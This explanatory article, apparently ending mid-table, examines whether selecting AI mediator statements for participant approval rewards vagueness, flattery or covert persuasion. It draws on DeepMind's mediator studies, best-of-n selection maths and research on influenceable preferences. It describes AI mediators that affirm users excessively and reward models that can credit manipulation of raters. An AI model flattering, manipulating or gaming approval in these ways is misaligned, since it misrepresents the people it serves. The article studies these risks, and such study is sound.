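# Does training AI mediators to win approval make them vague, flattering or persuasive?

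## How an AI mediator is trained to win approval

An AI mediator is a system that takes in the views of people who disagree and writes text meant to be acceptable to them. It is modeled on the older practice of caucus mediation, in which a human mediator meets each party in private and then proposes an agreement that all of them might sign. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, can draft such a proposal within seconds, and researchers hope to use them with groups too large for any human mediator. AI mediators are usually compared with citizens' assemblies, in which a small representative sample of the public meets to discuss a policy question. Assemblies are slow and expensive, and some members get heard more than others.

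An AI mediator's group statement is the text it offers as the common ground of a group. Other digital tools for deliberation don't produce one. *Habermolt* (2026) describes the platform Pol.is as using voting and clustering to map where people disagree, without reducing the result to a single text. An AI facilitator, by contrast, takes part in a live group discussion by summarizing, asking questions or prompting people.

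An AI mediator can write many candidate group statements, so it needs a way to choose among them. The best-known systems keep the one they predict participants will approve of most. But people can approve of a statement because it sets out the group's views well, because it says hardly anything, because it is pleasant to read, or because reading it changed their minds. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* (2026) finds a recurring complaint among critics that endorsement alone is not an adequate measure, and that participants must also be able to trace and contest how their contributions appear. *AI Should Facilitate Democratic Deliberation at Scale* (2026) calls on researchers to evaluate the quality of deliberation rather than user satisfaction. Whether the critics' complaint is fair depends a good deal on exactly what these systems reward, which is more complicated than maximizing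 approval.

### From five opinions to one statement

The design comes from a system that Bakker, Chadwick and colleagues built at DeepMind (now Google DeepMind) and described in *Fine-tuning language models to find agreement among humans with diverse preferences* (2022). It ran on Chinchilla, a language model with 70 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts). Newer models have long since surpassed Chinchilla, but the design is still used.

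The team first wrote 152 questions that people could disagree about, had Chinchilla generate 3,500 more in the same style, and kept 2,922 after reading them all. Most are about British policy on issues such as railways, speed limits and junk food taxes. The team threw out questions that seemed likely to draw extremist or discriminatory answers, so the system learned from fairly civil disagreements.

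Next, 3,211 UK residents took part in 746 groups. In a typical session, four or five of them considered a question such as "Should we lower the speed limit on roads?" Each person first rated a position statement ("We should lower the speed limit on roads") on a seven-point scale from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", then had five minutes to write an opinion of 10 to 200 words. The team asked them not to look anything up and disabled pasting.

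The opinions went into a prompt that described a citizens' jury that had considered the question, and stopped where the jury's "consensus view" should follow, leaving the model to write it. The wording implies that the jury agreed on something, even before any training for approval. The model completed the prompt sixteen times, with the opinions in a new random order each time, producing sixteen candidate statements.

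Another model, called a personalized reward model, is used to choose among the sixteen candidate statements. Given the question, one person's written opinion and one candidate, it returns a number predicting how much that person will agree with the candidate. For five people and sixteen candidates, that makes eighty numbers. The written opinion is the model's only information about each person, so if someone writes two careless sentences, the predictions for her are based on those alone.

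An aggregation rule turns individual scores or rankings into one choice for the group. The main version of the 2022 system averaged the scores. Suppose, with invented numbers on the participants' own scale, that one candidate has predicted scores of 6, 6, 6, 6 and 1, and another has 5, 5, 5, 5 and 4. The averages are 5 and 4.8, so the first candidate wins, and the fifth person gets a statement she strongly disagrees with. A rule based only on the lowest score would pick the second candidate. Bakker and colleagues built the system to accept either rule, or any of a family of welfare functions between them.

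Generating many candidate statements and keeping the one with the best predicted score is called re-ranking. Participants then saw the selected statement, usually mixed in with statements from other batches or other versions of the system, and rated how strongly they agreed with it. "Endorsement" here means that rating.

Tessler, Bakker and colleagues (2024) point out in *AI can help humans find common ground in democratic deliberation* that people may endorse a statement because it seems to be the outcome of a fair process, even if it doesn't entirely match their own views. A high approval rating can therefore mean that someone agrees with the statement or that they think it fairly describes where the group ended up, and we can't tell which from the rating alone.

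### Where approval enters

Participants in the 2022 study rated each candidate statement for agreement and for quality. Under the instructions, a good statement was clear and coherent and justified its position, regardless of how much the participant agreed with it. Bakker and colleagues used the two ratings for different purposes, though most short descriptions of the system don't make this clear.

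The team used quality ratings to train the generator, the model that writes the candidates. They collected statements with a high average quality rating and fine-tuned Chinchilla on them, which means they trained it further on these examples so that it would write similar statements. (The main text gives the threshold as 6 out of 7. The appendix says that a threshold of 5, "somewhat good quality", worked better for the training examples, and that 6 applied to the examples held back for checking.) They left agreement out of this filter because they wanted the sixteen candidates to take a range of stances.

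The team trained the reward model on participants' agreement ratings. Each participant rated six candidate statements, which gives fifteen possible pairs, and the model learned to predict which statement in a pair the participant preferred, given that person's opinion. The team dropped pairs whose ratings differed by one point or less. They also had everyone rate everything twice and dropped the people who contradicted themselves too often, about a third of the training group. For some candidates, the system silently left out one or two of the opinions, so that the reward model could also learn from the ratings of people whose views a statement had ignored.

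The abstract describes fine-tuning a model to "maximize the expected approval" of a group, but this phrase combines two steps, fine-tuning the generator and re-ranking its drafts. The re-ranking step used approval to choose among drafts the generator had already written, while no step of the training directly pushed the generator towards statements that people agree with. Re-ranking can therefore select the blandest or most flattering of sixteen drafts, but it cannot make any of them blander or more flattering.

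In practice, the separation between quality and agreement was incomplete. The team went through the training cycle twice, and in the second cycle people rated the quality of statements that the reward model had already put at the top of a batch. The "high quality" examples from that cycle therefore came from a pool preselected for predicted agreement. Even earlier, some of the first statements came from a prompt containing worked examples, which the team drew from those that scored best on group welfare. Bakker and colleagues also raise the possibility that people use "quality" as a proxy for agreement. Approval probably influenced the generator in some of these ways, but it is hard to say how much.

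### What the Habermas Machine changed

Two years later much the same team published a successor in *Science*, the Habermas Machine. It is named after the philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who proposed that rational people who deliberate under idealized conditions will come to agree. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, call it perhaps the most prominent AI tool for this purpose. The machine keeps the 70-billion-parameter generator and pairs it with a much smaller 1.4-billion-parameter reward model. It differs from its predecessor mainly in how it counts votes and what happens after the vote.

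Averaging scores assumes that your 6 and my 6 mean the same thing. Tessler, Evans and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Mediation Improve Democratic Deliberation?*, call that assumption questionable, and add that it may reward people who exaggerate their likes and dislikes. The Habermas Machine works with rankings instead. Participants put several statements in order, the team broke each ordering into pairs, and the reward model learned to fit them with a standard formula, the Bradley–Terry model. Each statement *a* gets a score *r*(*a*) for a given person, and the probability that she prefers *a* to *b* is

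P(*a* over *b*) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(*r*(*a*) − *r*(*b*)))).

Equal scores give even odds, and a lead of 2 gives a probability of about 88 percent. When the machine is running, it uses these scores only to rank the sixteen candidates for each person, so how strongly someone prefers one candidate to another doesn't affect the count.

The predicted rankings then serve as ballots in a simulated election. The winner is chosen by the Schulze method, which a number of political parties and software projects use for their internal votes. For every pair of candidates, the method counts how many voters rank each one above the other. A candidate that beats every rival head to head wins. Sometimes there is no such candidate, because A beats B, B beats C and C beats A. The method then compares chains of victories, counting each chain as only as strong as its weakest victory. A candidate wins if its strongest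 chain to every rival is at least as strong as that rival's strongest chain back.

The developers chose this rule partly because of how it handles near-copies, which are common when one model drafts sixteen statements from the same five opinions. If three of the five people want lower limits near schools, and three drafts say so in almost identical words, a vote for one favourite each might give those drafts one vote apiece. A draft against lower limits would then win with the other two votes. Voting theorists call such near-copies clones. Schulze (2018), in *The Schulze Method of Voting*, proves that clones cannot upset the result in this way under his method. But Chooi and colleagues warn that this protection covers only exact clones, meaning statements that every voter treats alike in relation to all the others, and that drafts which are merely similar can still affect the outcome.

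Up to this point, nobody has cast a real vote. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) remarks that the machine infers what people want instead of asking them. Participants vote in the next stage. The procedure normally runs four times, each time choosing a winner from sixteen drafts, and the participants see the four winners. They rate each for endorsement ("do you personally agree with this statement?") and for quality, and they rank them. The same Schulze rule, applied to these real rankings, then selects one statement from the original 64 drafts.

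Next, in the critique round, each participant privately writes a short critique of the winning statement. The generator uses the critiques, the original opinions and the winning statement to draft revisions. The reward model now predicts each person's ranking from their opinion and critique, and the simulated and real elections run again. Finally, the participants choose between the first winner and the revised one. A full round on one question takes about 15 minutes, and the participants know throughout that an algorithm writes the statements.

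The two kinds of rating mostly kept their separate roles. *habermas machine*, an explainer on the forum LessWrong that draws on the paper's supplement, reports that the team fine-tuned the generator in three passes, each time on statements with an average quality above 5. The reward model learned from rankings, with quality ratings as a secondary signal, so the two kinds of rating were mixed here too. Tessler and colleagues nonetheless describe the group statement as "designed to maximize endorsement". That is a fair description of the whole pipeline, because once the generator has learned to write well, every choice between statements goes to the one the group prefers or is predicted to prefer. The systems trained this way did win high endorsement, but it is harder to see what else the process may have selected for.

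### Faithful representation, and three ways to miss it

Approval of a group statement needs to be compared with how faithfully the statement represents participants. A statement is faithful if it says what they hold, including their disagreements, and adds nothing they would reject. Researchers usually measure only part of this. *Can AI Truly Represent Your Voice in Deliberations?* (2025), for instance, scores representativeness by whether a summary covers an individual's opinion. Coverage is necessary, but a statement could mention everyone's concerns without showing that people drew opposite conclusions from them.

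An example from Bakker and colleagues, picked at random from the divisive questions with three opinions, shows how demanding the definition is. One participant thought the higher speed limits were fine but wanted some of the lower ones, such as 30 mph in built-up areas, reduced and better enforced. Another wanted limits lowered because of pollution, fuel use and road deaths. A third thought the limits were mainly fine and approved of lower ones around schools and parks. According to the machine's statement, current limits were appropriate, but there should be stricter enforcement near schools and more education about how fast driving affects fuel efficiency and pollution. The statement includes the second participant's reasons but omits her conclusion, along with the first participant's wish for lower limits in built-up areas. It also adds the proposal for education, which none of the participants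 had mentioned.

The omissions count against the statement, but it is less clear whether the addition does. Mediators often help by proposing something that no party had thought of. The LessWrong explainer describes a session on compulsory voting in which the Habermas Machine suggested that the government encourage turnout without making voting compulsory. This is why the definition excludes only additions that participants would reject. The statement is only one example, so it can't show how common such lapses are, but it does show that a statement can be unfaithful by leaving people out without being vague, flattering or manipulative. Those three are more specific suspicions about what approval might reward, and they are easiest to tell apart by comparing invented sentences on the same question.

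Vague wording rules out so little that people with opposed views can each accept it. An example is "We believe that every road should have a speed limit that suits it." All three participants could honestly sign this statement, but a minister could not tell from it whether to lower any speed limits.

Sycophancy is telling people what they like to hear, through praise or agreement, when accuracy calls for something else. The term comes from work on chat assistants. *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026) cites a popular definition of it as the tendency to give answers that match a user's beliefs over truthful ones. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) separates agreement, where a model echoes a claim that contradicts the answer it would otherwise give, from praise of the user, which can accompany a right or a wrong answer. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) adds that the praise can be for a person's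 arguments as well as for the person.

These definitions need some adjustment for a mediator, because it has several readers who disagree with one another and a question like "should we lower the speed limit?" has no answer key. Accuracy has to mean correctly describing what the group's members think and how they arrived at it. Group statements tend to be written as "we", so praise becomes self-congratulation: "After weighing the evidence with great care, we have reached a wise and balanced view: limits on main roads should stay, and 30 mph limits near schools should fall to 20." The claim about weighing evidence would be false if the members had typed for five minutes and been told not to look anything up, but the policy is definite and may be what they want.

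Quiet persuasion is wording that raises approval by moving participants' views, without being presented as an argument. An example is "As people who want children to get home safely, we support a 20 mph limit in every town." The opening is true of everyone in the group, and the policy is specific. But the participant who thought limits were mostly fine never asked for this policy, and if she objects to it, she will also seem to object to the part about children. Bakker and colleagues did not train their model to take sides, but they warned that a system able to persuade could learn to present arguments manipulatively.

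Persuasion is harder to judge than vagueness or flattery, because changing people's minds is a large part of the purpose of deliberation. The problem here is that the mediator presented a preference for 20 mph as the group's existing view. There would be little to object to if it had written, "Here is a reason to prefer 20 mph; what do you make of it?"

A check that catches one of these failures can miss another. Checking for accuracy will miss the sentence about suitable speed limits, because it is true, and checking for substance will miss the self-congratulating one, because it names the roads and the numbers. The sentence about children can pass both checks, depending on when someone does them. "We support a 20 mph limit in every town" was false of at least one participant before they read it, but it may have become true by the time they rated it.

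## Why selecting for approval could reward vagueness, flattery and persuasion

A mediator that keeps the draft with the highest predicted approval selects partly for faithful representation and partly for whatever else people like. This is the basis of the theoretical case against these systems. Whether their statements become vague, flattering or manipulative depends on how many drafts the mediator chooses from and whether the other things people like come at the expense of faithful representation.

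### What picking the best draft picks up

Suppose a draft's predicted approval is the sum of how faithfully it represents the group and everything else, which we'll call error. Error includes the reward model's mistakes and any credit a draft gets for being pleasant, inoffensive or persuasive. To keep the arithmetic simple, suppose both parts are normally distributed, vary equally from draft to draft, and are independent of each other.

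The best of 16 draws from a normal distribution lies on average 1.77 standard deviations above the mean, and the best of 32 lies 2.07 above it. Representation would improve by those amounts if the mediator could observe it directly. But the mediator observes only the sum of representation and error, so a draft can win because of either. Since the two vary equally, each accounts for half of the winner's lead. The winner is therefore about 1.25 standard deviations more representative than the average draft with 16 candidates, and 1.46 with 32, the number Tessler and colleagues use as their example in 2026. Its error is also higher than the average draft's by the same amount.

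Therefore, only half of the apparent gain is real. Under these assumptions, choosing by approval still yields about 70 percent of the improvement in representation that a perfect score would yield. Choosing by approval works less well if error varies more than representation does. If the standard deviation of error is twice that of representation, error accounts for four fifths of the winner's lead, and the real gain from sixteen drafts drops to about 0.8.

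The independence assumption matters most. It is fairly plausible for self-congratulation, because a generator can put "after weighing the evidence with great care" in front of either a faithful or an unfaithful statement. It is much less plausible for vagueness. A draft that leaves out the specific things people said may gain approval precisely because it represents them less well.

The draft with the highest score can represent the group worse, on average, than a draft picked at random. This happens when error varies more than representation and the two have a strong enough negative correlation. If error has twice the standard deviation of representation, for example, the correlation must be below −0.5. If they vary equally, it can't happen at any correlation. Vagueness is more likely than flattery to create a negative correlation, because vague wording tends to replace a good statement,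 while flattery can be added to one.

### How far sixteen drafts can push

One defence of these systems is that re-ranking a few drafts puts only weak pressure on the text. This is clearly right in one sense. The generator has to write a statement before it can be chosen, so picking one of sixteen drafts, by any rule, makes a given statement at most sixteen times as likely as it would be with a single draft.

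Researchers usually measure this kind of drift with the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. Roughly, they take the logarithm of how many times likelier each selected text has become, and average it over the selected texts. For the best of *n* drafts, a widely used formula gives

log *n* − (*n* − 1)/*n*,

which comes to 1.84 for sixteen drafts and 2.50 for 32. The units are nats, which go with natural logarithms. In plainer terms, a typical winner has become about six times likelier with sixteen drafts and twelve times likelier with 32.

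Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy*, proved that the formula is only an upper bound, although many papers had treated it as exact. Their counterexample is a model with two equally likely outputs. Its drift can't exceed log 2, or about 0.69 nats, however many samples it draws, while the formula grows without limit. The bound should be close to the actual drift for group statements, because a model that writes whole paragraphs hardly ever produces the same one twice.

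Reinforcement learning has no such ceiling. It trains the generator itself to produce text with a higher score, usually with a penalty for drifting away from the original model. In the version that Beirami and colleagues set out, training looks for the model π that maximizes

(expected score) − β × KL(π, original model).

The solution multiplies the original probability of each text by e^(score/β) and rescales the results so that they sum to one. β, the weight the developer puts on the penalty, controls how strongly the scores change the probabilities, and the number of drafts plays no role. If one statement scores a point higher than another, training multiplies its odds relative to the other by 2.7 when β is 1, and by about 22,000 when β is 0.1. *Information Theoretic Guarantees For Policy Alignment In Large Language Models* (2024) compares the two methods, including the case where the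 drift of the reinforcement-learning model exceeds the best-of-*n* bound. Re-ranking would almost never produce a bland formula that the original generator would write once in ten thousand drafts, but reinforcement learning could make it the usual output.

The defence is weaker for things that the generator already does fairly often. Suppose 5 percent of its drafts are vague, and the reward model always prefers a vague draft when there is one. With sixteen drafts, the winning statement is then vague 56 percent of the time, and with 32 drafts, 81 percent. A reward model that consistent is an extreme case, but it shows that vagueness can become common even under a sixteenfold limit. Beirami and colleagues also point out that the best of *n* drafts can outscore a single draft in up to *n*/(*n* + 1) of comparisons, which is 94 percent for sixteen, so selection can win most of the available approval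 while changing the text rather little.

But if only 1 percent of drafts are vague, even that extreme reward model picks a vague one just 15 percent of the time. The outcome therefore depends heavily on the generator, which Bakker and colleagues trained on statements with high quality ratings. An empty statement should get a low quality rating, because it has no position to justify.

But this protection depends on how reliable the quality ratings are, and the same participants rated both quality and agreement. The re-ranked statements received more "excellent quality" ratings than single drafts from the same generator. This is decent evidence that re-ranking was not favouring empty text if participants followed the instructions, but much weaker evidence if their quality ratings partly reflected agreement, which the team thought possible. Bakker and colleagues say they don't know exactly why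 people preferred the statements.

Selection pressure also builds up when a system selects more than once. If a team trains its generator to imitate the winners and then picks the best of sixteen again, the limit rises from sixteen to 256. The Habermas Machine doesn't do this directly, but its critique round has a mild version of the effect. The generator's input includes the first winner when it drafts the revisions, so whatever helped that statement win is likely to reappear in them.

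### Why a vague statement might win

The simplest argument that approval favours vagueness is that a specific claim is less likely to be accepted by everyone, especially in a large group. Suppose each person independently has a 0.9 probability of accepting a specific claim, such as "limits near schools should fall to 20 mph". Everyone in a group of five will accept it 59 percent of the time (0.9⁵), but everyone in a group of fifty will accept it only about 0.5 percent of the time. For a vaguer claim that each person accepts with probability 0.99, the figures are 95 percent and 61 percent. The vague claim is therefore less than twice as likely as the specific one to be accepted by everyone in the small group, but over a hundred times as likely in the large group.

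This result applies only to a mediator that needs everyone's agreement, and neither of the DeepMind systems does. If acceptance is averaged across people instead, the specific claim has an expected acceptance of 90 percent whether there are five people or fifty.

Under an averaging rule, a statement loses approval as it makes more claims. Suppose a reader withholds her approval if she rejects any claim in the statement, and has a 90 percent chance of accepting each one, independently of the others. She then approves of a statement with one claim 90 percent of the time and a statement with five claims 59 percent of the time, whatever the size of her group. This is a reason to expect short statements. Group size can still matter indirectly, because a large group is likely to hold a wider range of views, which makes any specific claim harder to accept.

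Tessler and colleagues similarly warn in their 2026 paper that expanding the Habermas Machine's procedure to large groups and optimizing for endorsement might lead to "short, bland statements that say ..." They don't claim to have observed this, and they add that small groups received informative statements.

They also worry that nobody can easily check a statement based on a thousand opinions. That would weaken the protection that quality ratings provide when it is needed most. A participant who hasn't read the other 999 opinions can't tell whether a statement is bland because people agreed on little or because the mediator left out what they said.

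Their preferred solution is to keep each mediation small. A thousand residents could sit at a hundred virtual tables of ten. The mediator would find common ground at each table, then among the tables in each cluster of ten, and finally among the ten clusters. People could inspect the statement at every level, so it would be easier to see where a detail went missing. But a specific claim would have to survive three mediations, and the proposal gives no reason to expect the final statement to be less bland than one written in a single step.

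Vagueness can win in small groups too. Here are invented ratings from five people for three statements, on the seven-point scale that participants used.

| Statement | Ann | Ben | Cal | Dee | Eve | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Majority statement | 7 | 7 | 7 | 1 | 1 | 4.6 |
| Specific compromise | 6 | 6 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 4.8 |
| Vague statement | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5.0 |

The vague statement has the highest mean, although three of the five people like it least. A rule that counts rankings can choose differently. If Dee and Eve gave the vague statement a 4 instead of a 5, its mean would fall to 4.6 and the compromise would win. So the example depends on people being willing to "somewhat agree" with a sentence that tells them very little. Some would, since it contains nothing to object to, but others might rate it lower for that reason.

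It's also possible that the five of them share nothing more specific. A vague statement would then accurately report what they agree on, and it would be unfair to blame the mediator for it. But a faithful statement also includes their disagreements, and it can describe those in detail: "We all want children to be safe near schools. Three of us would lower the limit there to 20 mph, and two would leave it alone." Dee and Eve could both agree with all of this, and Tessler and colleagues count such a statement of a group's agreements and differences as one kind of common ground.

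Re-ranking can choose such a statement only if the generator writes one, and a prompt that asks for a jury's "consensus view" is unlikely to produce one. Some of the vagueness that critics blame on selecting for approval may instead come from asking for consensus. *Accountable Human-AI Deliberation with LLMs* describes a related objection by Volpe, who argues that Habermas himself never wanted deliberation to be structured toward consensus.

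Some designers have taken precautions against empty statements. *Generative Social Choice* (2025) describes a system that writes a slate of statements for different subgroups instead of one statement for everybody. Its prompt asks for a "single, clear stance" in great detail, without a list of several viewpoints. The system also enforces a minimum length so that "meaningful statements" reach the slate. It looks first for statements with high approval, then lowers the bar in steps, and waives the minimum length only once the bar reaches zero. The designers evidently thought that very short statements might otherwise get through, though their precaution doesn't show how often that would happen. Asking for a single stance also makes more sense for a like-minded subgroup than for a divided group.

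### Do people prefer vague positions?

Political scientists have studied this question for decades, because candidates for office have much the same incentive as a mediator. Shepsle's *The Strategy of Ambiguity* (1972) treated an ambiguous candidate as a lottery over policies. A voter who hears "I'll do something about speed limits" has to weigh the policies that might follow, and whether she likes the gamble depends on her attitude to risk.

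Suppose a voter wants a 20 mph limit. One candidate promises 30, and another is vague, so that 20, 30 and 40 seem equally likely. If she is averse to risk, large misses bother her disproportionately. We might express this by squaring the distance between the limit she wants and the one she gets. The precise candidate then has a penalty of 100 and the vague one an average penalty of 167, so she prefers the precise one. If she cares relatively little about how large a miss is, we might take the square root of the distance instead. The penalties are then 3.2 and 2.5, so she prefers the vague one. But a voter who wants exactly 30 prefers the precise candidate under either formula, because that candidate promises what she wants and the vague one might not deliver it. In this model, vagueness appeals mainly to people who don't want the specific option on offer. In the table, that includes Dee and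 Eve but not Ann, Ben and Cal.

*The Electoral Implications of Candidate Ambiguity* (Tomz and Van Houweling, 2009) tested ideas like these in a survey experiment with 1,001 American adults. Respondents placed themselves on a seven-point scale from large increases to large decreases in government services. They then chose between a candidate who took one position on the scale and a candidate whose position covered three of the seven points. The candidates had party labels for half of the respondents and only letters for the other half.

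Across all the match-ups, people chose the vague candidate about 50 percent of the time, with or without party labels. That average conceals large differences:

- When the precise candidate stood in the middle of the vague candidate's range, so that only vagueness separated them, 32 percent chose the vague one without party labels and 50 percent with them.
- When the precise candidate also stood exactly where the respondent did, 25 percent still chose the vague one without labels, though some of these choices were probably mistakes.
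- When the respondent stood between the two, equally far from the precise position and the middle of the vague range, 64 percent chose the vague one without labels and 62 percent with them.

The 32 percent figure comes closest here to testing vagueness by itself, and it is evidence against the critics' view because about two thirds of people preferred the specific option. Tomz and Van Houweling caution that showing two candidates who differed only in vagueness may have seemed to implicitly criticize the vague one. The 64 percent figure supports the critics, since it comes from people whom neither candidate matched. This broadly fits Shepsle's reasoning, although Tomz and Van Houweling estimate that attitudes to risk and wishful thinking together account for only about a quarter of the support for vague candidates.

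They also found that, without party labels, people who were extremely sure of their own position were about 9 percentage points less likely to choose the vague candidate, although the uncertainty range just includes zero. A mediator's participants, who may have spent five minutes on an opinion without looking anything up, are perhaps less sure than most. With party labels, people imagined that a vague candidate from their own party stood about a third of a scale step closer to them than the stated range implied, but they didn't place vague candidates from the other party significantly further away. A group statement written as "we" might encourage the same charitable reading, but that is a guess.

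Later studies of candidates had mixed results. Simas, in *Medicare for All, Some, or None?*, ran a survey experiment based on Kamala Harris's unclear position on health care in the 2020 presidential race. Ambiguity gave Harris little or no advantage over two Democratic rivals, and it hurt her against one of them, Elizabeth Warren, among some respondents. In a laboratory experiment, *Ambiguous Platforms and Correlated Preferences* (2022) found that people playing candidates often chose ambiguous platforms and won notable support. Ambiguity was more popular among voters away from the centre when one candidate was a known centrist. If this carries over to mediation, a moderate compromise could make people away from the centre prefer a vaguer statement.

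There are good reasons to doubt that the survey result carries over neatly to AI mediators. People who vote for a vague candidate are judging what the candidate will do in office, while participants who endorse a vague statement aren't electing anyone. The statements that critics fear are also far vaguer than the candidates in the survey. "Every road should have a suitable speed limit" covers the whole scale, while the survey's vague candidates covered three sevenths of it. When Tomz and Van Houweling coded what American candidates said about future tax policy in the 2007–2008 debates, fewer than 1 percent of the statements were as vague as the speed limit example.

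No published study appears to have directly tested how specificity affects agreement, by showing people group statements that differ only in how specific they are and asking how much they agree. In a fairly similar study, *Agora*, Ravi, Gokhale and colleagues (2026) had 44 students draft policies on the minimum wage and on hiring foreign workers. A language model predicted how much each of 90 interviewees would support a draft, and the students revised their drafts to raise the total predicted support, with a $50 bonus for the most popular ones. In effect, the students did by hand what a mediator does by re-ranking.

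That study's scoring guide has a separate grade for specificity because an ambiguous policy ("the wage should be fair") may win high support and still be low quality. But the experiment varied whether students could hear the interviewees' reasons, not how specific the policies were. Students who heard the reasons wrote policies that acknowledged more viewpoints.

The simple argument for vagueness leaves out that extra detail can win supporters as well as lose them, because it can give opponents the exception they wanted. Ravi and colleagues also mention that a user might find that adding state-by-state provisions to a minimum wage proposal wins over people who had opposed it.

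### Flattering a group and flattering one person

Flattery works differently when everyone reads the same text. If a statement praises Ann's argument for lower limits, Dee can see that too, and the reward model predicts Dee's reaction as well as Ann's. A mediator also can't flatter both of them by saying they are right about the speed limit unless it is vague about what they are right about, so with opposed readers this kind of sycophancy more or less turns into vagueness. Only praise for the whole group remains safe, such as a remark about how thoughtfully everyone has listened. That praise may be false, but it probably does less damage than taking sides.

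These limits disappear if the mediator talks to each person privately. It can tell Ann that her concern for children is compelling and tell Dee that she is right to distrust new restrictions, and neither will see what the other was told. The Habermas Machine doesn't hold such conversations, but Tessler and colleagues suggest adding one-on-one coaching, in which an AI helps people work out and express their views before the group stage. They warn that building rapport this way brings added risks of manipulation.

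*Automated Mediator for Human Negotiation* (Bergen and Kraus, 2026) gives an idea of what private sessions might be like. In the study, 38 students prepared for an imagined dispute with roommates over chores, quiet hours and guests. Twenty spent eight to ten minutes with a mediator built on GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, and the other eighteen spent as long with a professional human mediator.

Affirming content appeared in 36.6 percent of the AI's messages and 18.9 percent of the human mediators', even though a separate module screened every AI reply and was instructed to reject any that were purely validating. Before and after the session, the students rated how important each issue was to them on a five-point scale. The average rating rose by 0.20 with the AI and fell by 0.36 with the human mediators. Bergen and Kraus interpret the rise as a sign that people were becoming more entrenched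 in their positions.

Approval would not have revealed the problem. Trust in the mediator and confidence that everyone would get a good outcome rose by about the same amount in both groups, although some users commented that the AI was "too positive". The study is small and the dispute was imaginary. It also does not show that affirmation caused the difference in flexibility, because the AI and human mediators differed in many other ways. Bergen and Kraus did not train their system on participants' approval, so the affirmation presumably came from GPT-4o itself. It was also easy to reduce. When the AI was prompted in a second study to validate less and challenge vague answers, the rate dropped to 16.8 percent.

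### Ratings that come after reading

People rate a statement after reading it, when it may already have changed their views. Suppose one draft matches the participants' existing views well enough to earn an average rating of 5. Another draft matches them less well and would earn 4.5 on that basis, but its arguments persuade people, and they give it 5.5. A reward model trained on these ratings learns to score the second kind of draft higher, and the ratings don't record that a full point came from persuasion.

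The reward model uses the opinion each person wrote beforehand to predict how they will react after reading a statement. Because it learns to predict the later reaction, using the earlier opinion as input doesn't by itself hold the mediator to people's original views. Both DeepMind reward models learned from pairs of statements, so persuasion can affect the training when it changes which of the two a participant prefers.

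Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, give a general account of this problem. Most methods for training AI on human preferences assume that those preferences stay fixed. Carroll and colleagues let them depend on a person's "cognitive state", θ, which takes in beliefs and emotions as well as preferences and which the AI can change. Applied to a mediator in simplified form, a participant starts in state θ₀, reads statement *a*, and ends up in state θ₁. Her rating is then

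*R*(*a*, θ₁) = *R*(*a*, θ₀) + [*R*(*a*, θ₁) − *R*(*a*, θ₀)].

The first term on the right is how well the statement fits the views she already held. The term in brackets is how much reading the statement changed her opinion of it. The rating is the sum of the two, so a mediator can raise it by increasing either one.

In Carroll and colleagues' main example, a system can show conspiracy theories to a man called Bob. Bob would hate this at first, so the system loses 100 points for the first one. Once he believes in conspiracies he enjoys them, and each further one earns 100 points. If the score depends on how Bob feels at each moment, the total becomes positive only at the third step. If Bob scores every step at the end, the total is positive after one step, because his original objection no longer counts. Carroll and colleagues compare the usual way of training language models on human feedback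 to scoring at the end, since raters judge a response after reading it. They say this may reward a model for winning raters over by any means available, including "flattery, authoritativeness, or hiding information."

A mediator is more likely to use a confident tone or leave out a counterargument than to flatter individuals, because those two tactics would work in a text that everyone reads. The example also shows that influence can be rewarded even in a single step, so the risk remains even though mediators write a statement, collect ratings and stop, with no time to build a relationship with anyone.

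A re-ranking system won't necessarily persuade people. Carroll and colleagues show the best possible strategy under a given scoring rule, and a mediator choosing among sixteen drafts may come nowhere near it. It can pick a persuasive draft only if the generator produces one. Measuring how much reading a statement shifts opinion requires experiments with a comparison, because people may change their minds anyway. Carroll and colleagues define influence relative to how someone's preferences would have developed if the AI had done nothing. For a mediator, that means separating the effect of the statement from the effect of writing down an opinion and thinking about the question.

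Carroll and colleagues show that scoring statements only by the views people held at the start, which might seem safer, can lock people into those views, and that would be an odd goal for a deliberation. If Eve changes her mind after hearing a good argument, a mediator that still holds her to her old opinion isn't representing her. Carroll and colleagues compare eight ways of deciding which version of a person should count, and find that each either invites unwanted influence or makes the AI too cautious to do much.

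One of the cautious options allows an AI to act only if every version of the person would prefer the result to the AI doing nothing. A mediator following this rule could not win approval by converting people, because their earlier selves would also have to approve. But the rule would make vagueness more attractive, because each statement would have to satisfy more points of view, and a statement with very little content is the easiest for both the old Eve and the new Eve to accept.

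## Experiments with mediators trained on endorsement

The most direct evidence on the effects of selecting for approval comes from the two DeepMind projects, which tested their mediators with several thousand people in Britain. Neither team set out to measure vagueness, flattery or persuasion. The best-known results provide little evidence about them, but some of the less prominent comparisons are more useful.

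### How much re-ranking added

In 2022 Bakker and colleagues compared four systems. Two were ordinary Chinchilla models given a prompt, which for one of them included three worked examples. The third used the fine-tuned generator to write a single draft. The fourth was the full system, which chose the draft with the highest average predicted agreement out of sixteen. In groups of five, 530 people rated two statements from each system on topics similar to those in the training data. Another 267 people, in groups of four, did the same for topics unlike those in the training data.

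Groups preferred the full system to the two prompted models more than 70 percent of the time, and to the single-draft generator by a smaller margin. The full system scored higher whether the team compared each group's average rating or the rating of its least satisfied member, so its higher averages did not, on the whole, come from pleasing four people at the expense of the fifth.

On familiar topics, most of the improvement came from fine-tuning on statements with high quality ratings, which multiplied the odds of a higher agreement rating by about 1.5. Re-ranking statements by predicted agreement multiplied the odds by a further 1.13. On unfamiliar topics, the two effects were closer, at about 1.4 and 1.3. People therefore agreed more with statements from a generator trained on well-argued examples, even before re-ranking.

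The picture is different for unanimity. On about half of the questions, the group was divided beforehand, with at least one member on the other side. These are the results for those questions:

| System | Statements less divisive than the original position | Rounds with unanimous support |
|---|---|---|
| Prompted, no examples | 54.6% | 33.8% |
| Prompted, with examples | 53.1% | 31.6% |
| Fine-tuned, single draft | 58.8% | 31.9% |
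| Fine-tuned, best of sixteen | 65.6% | 40.8% |

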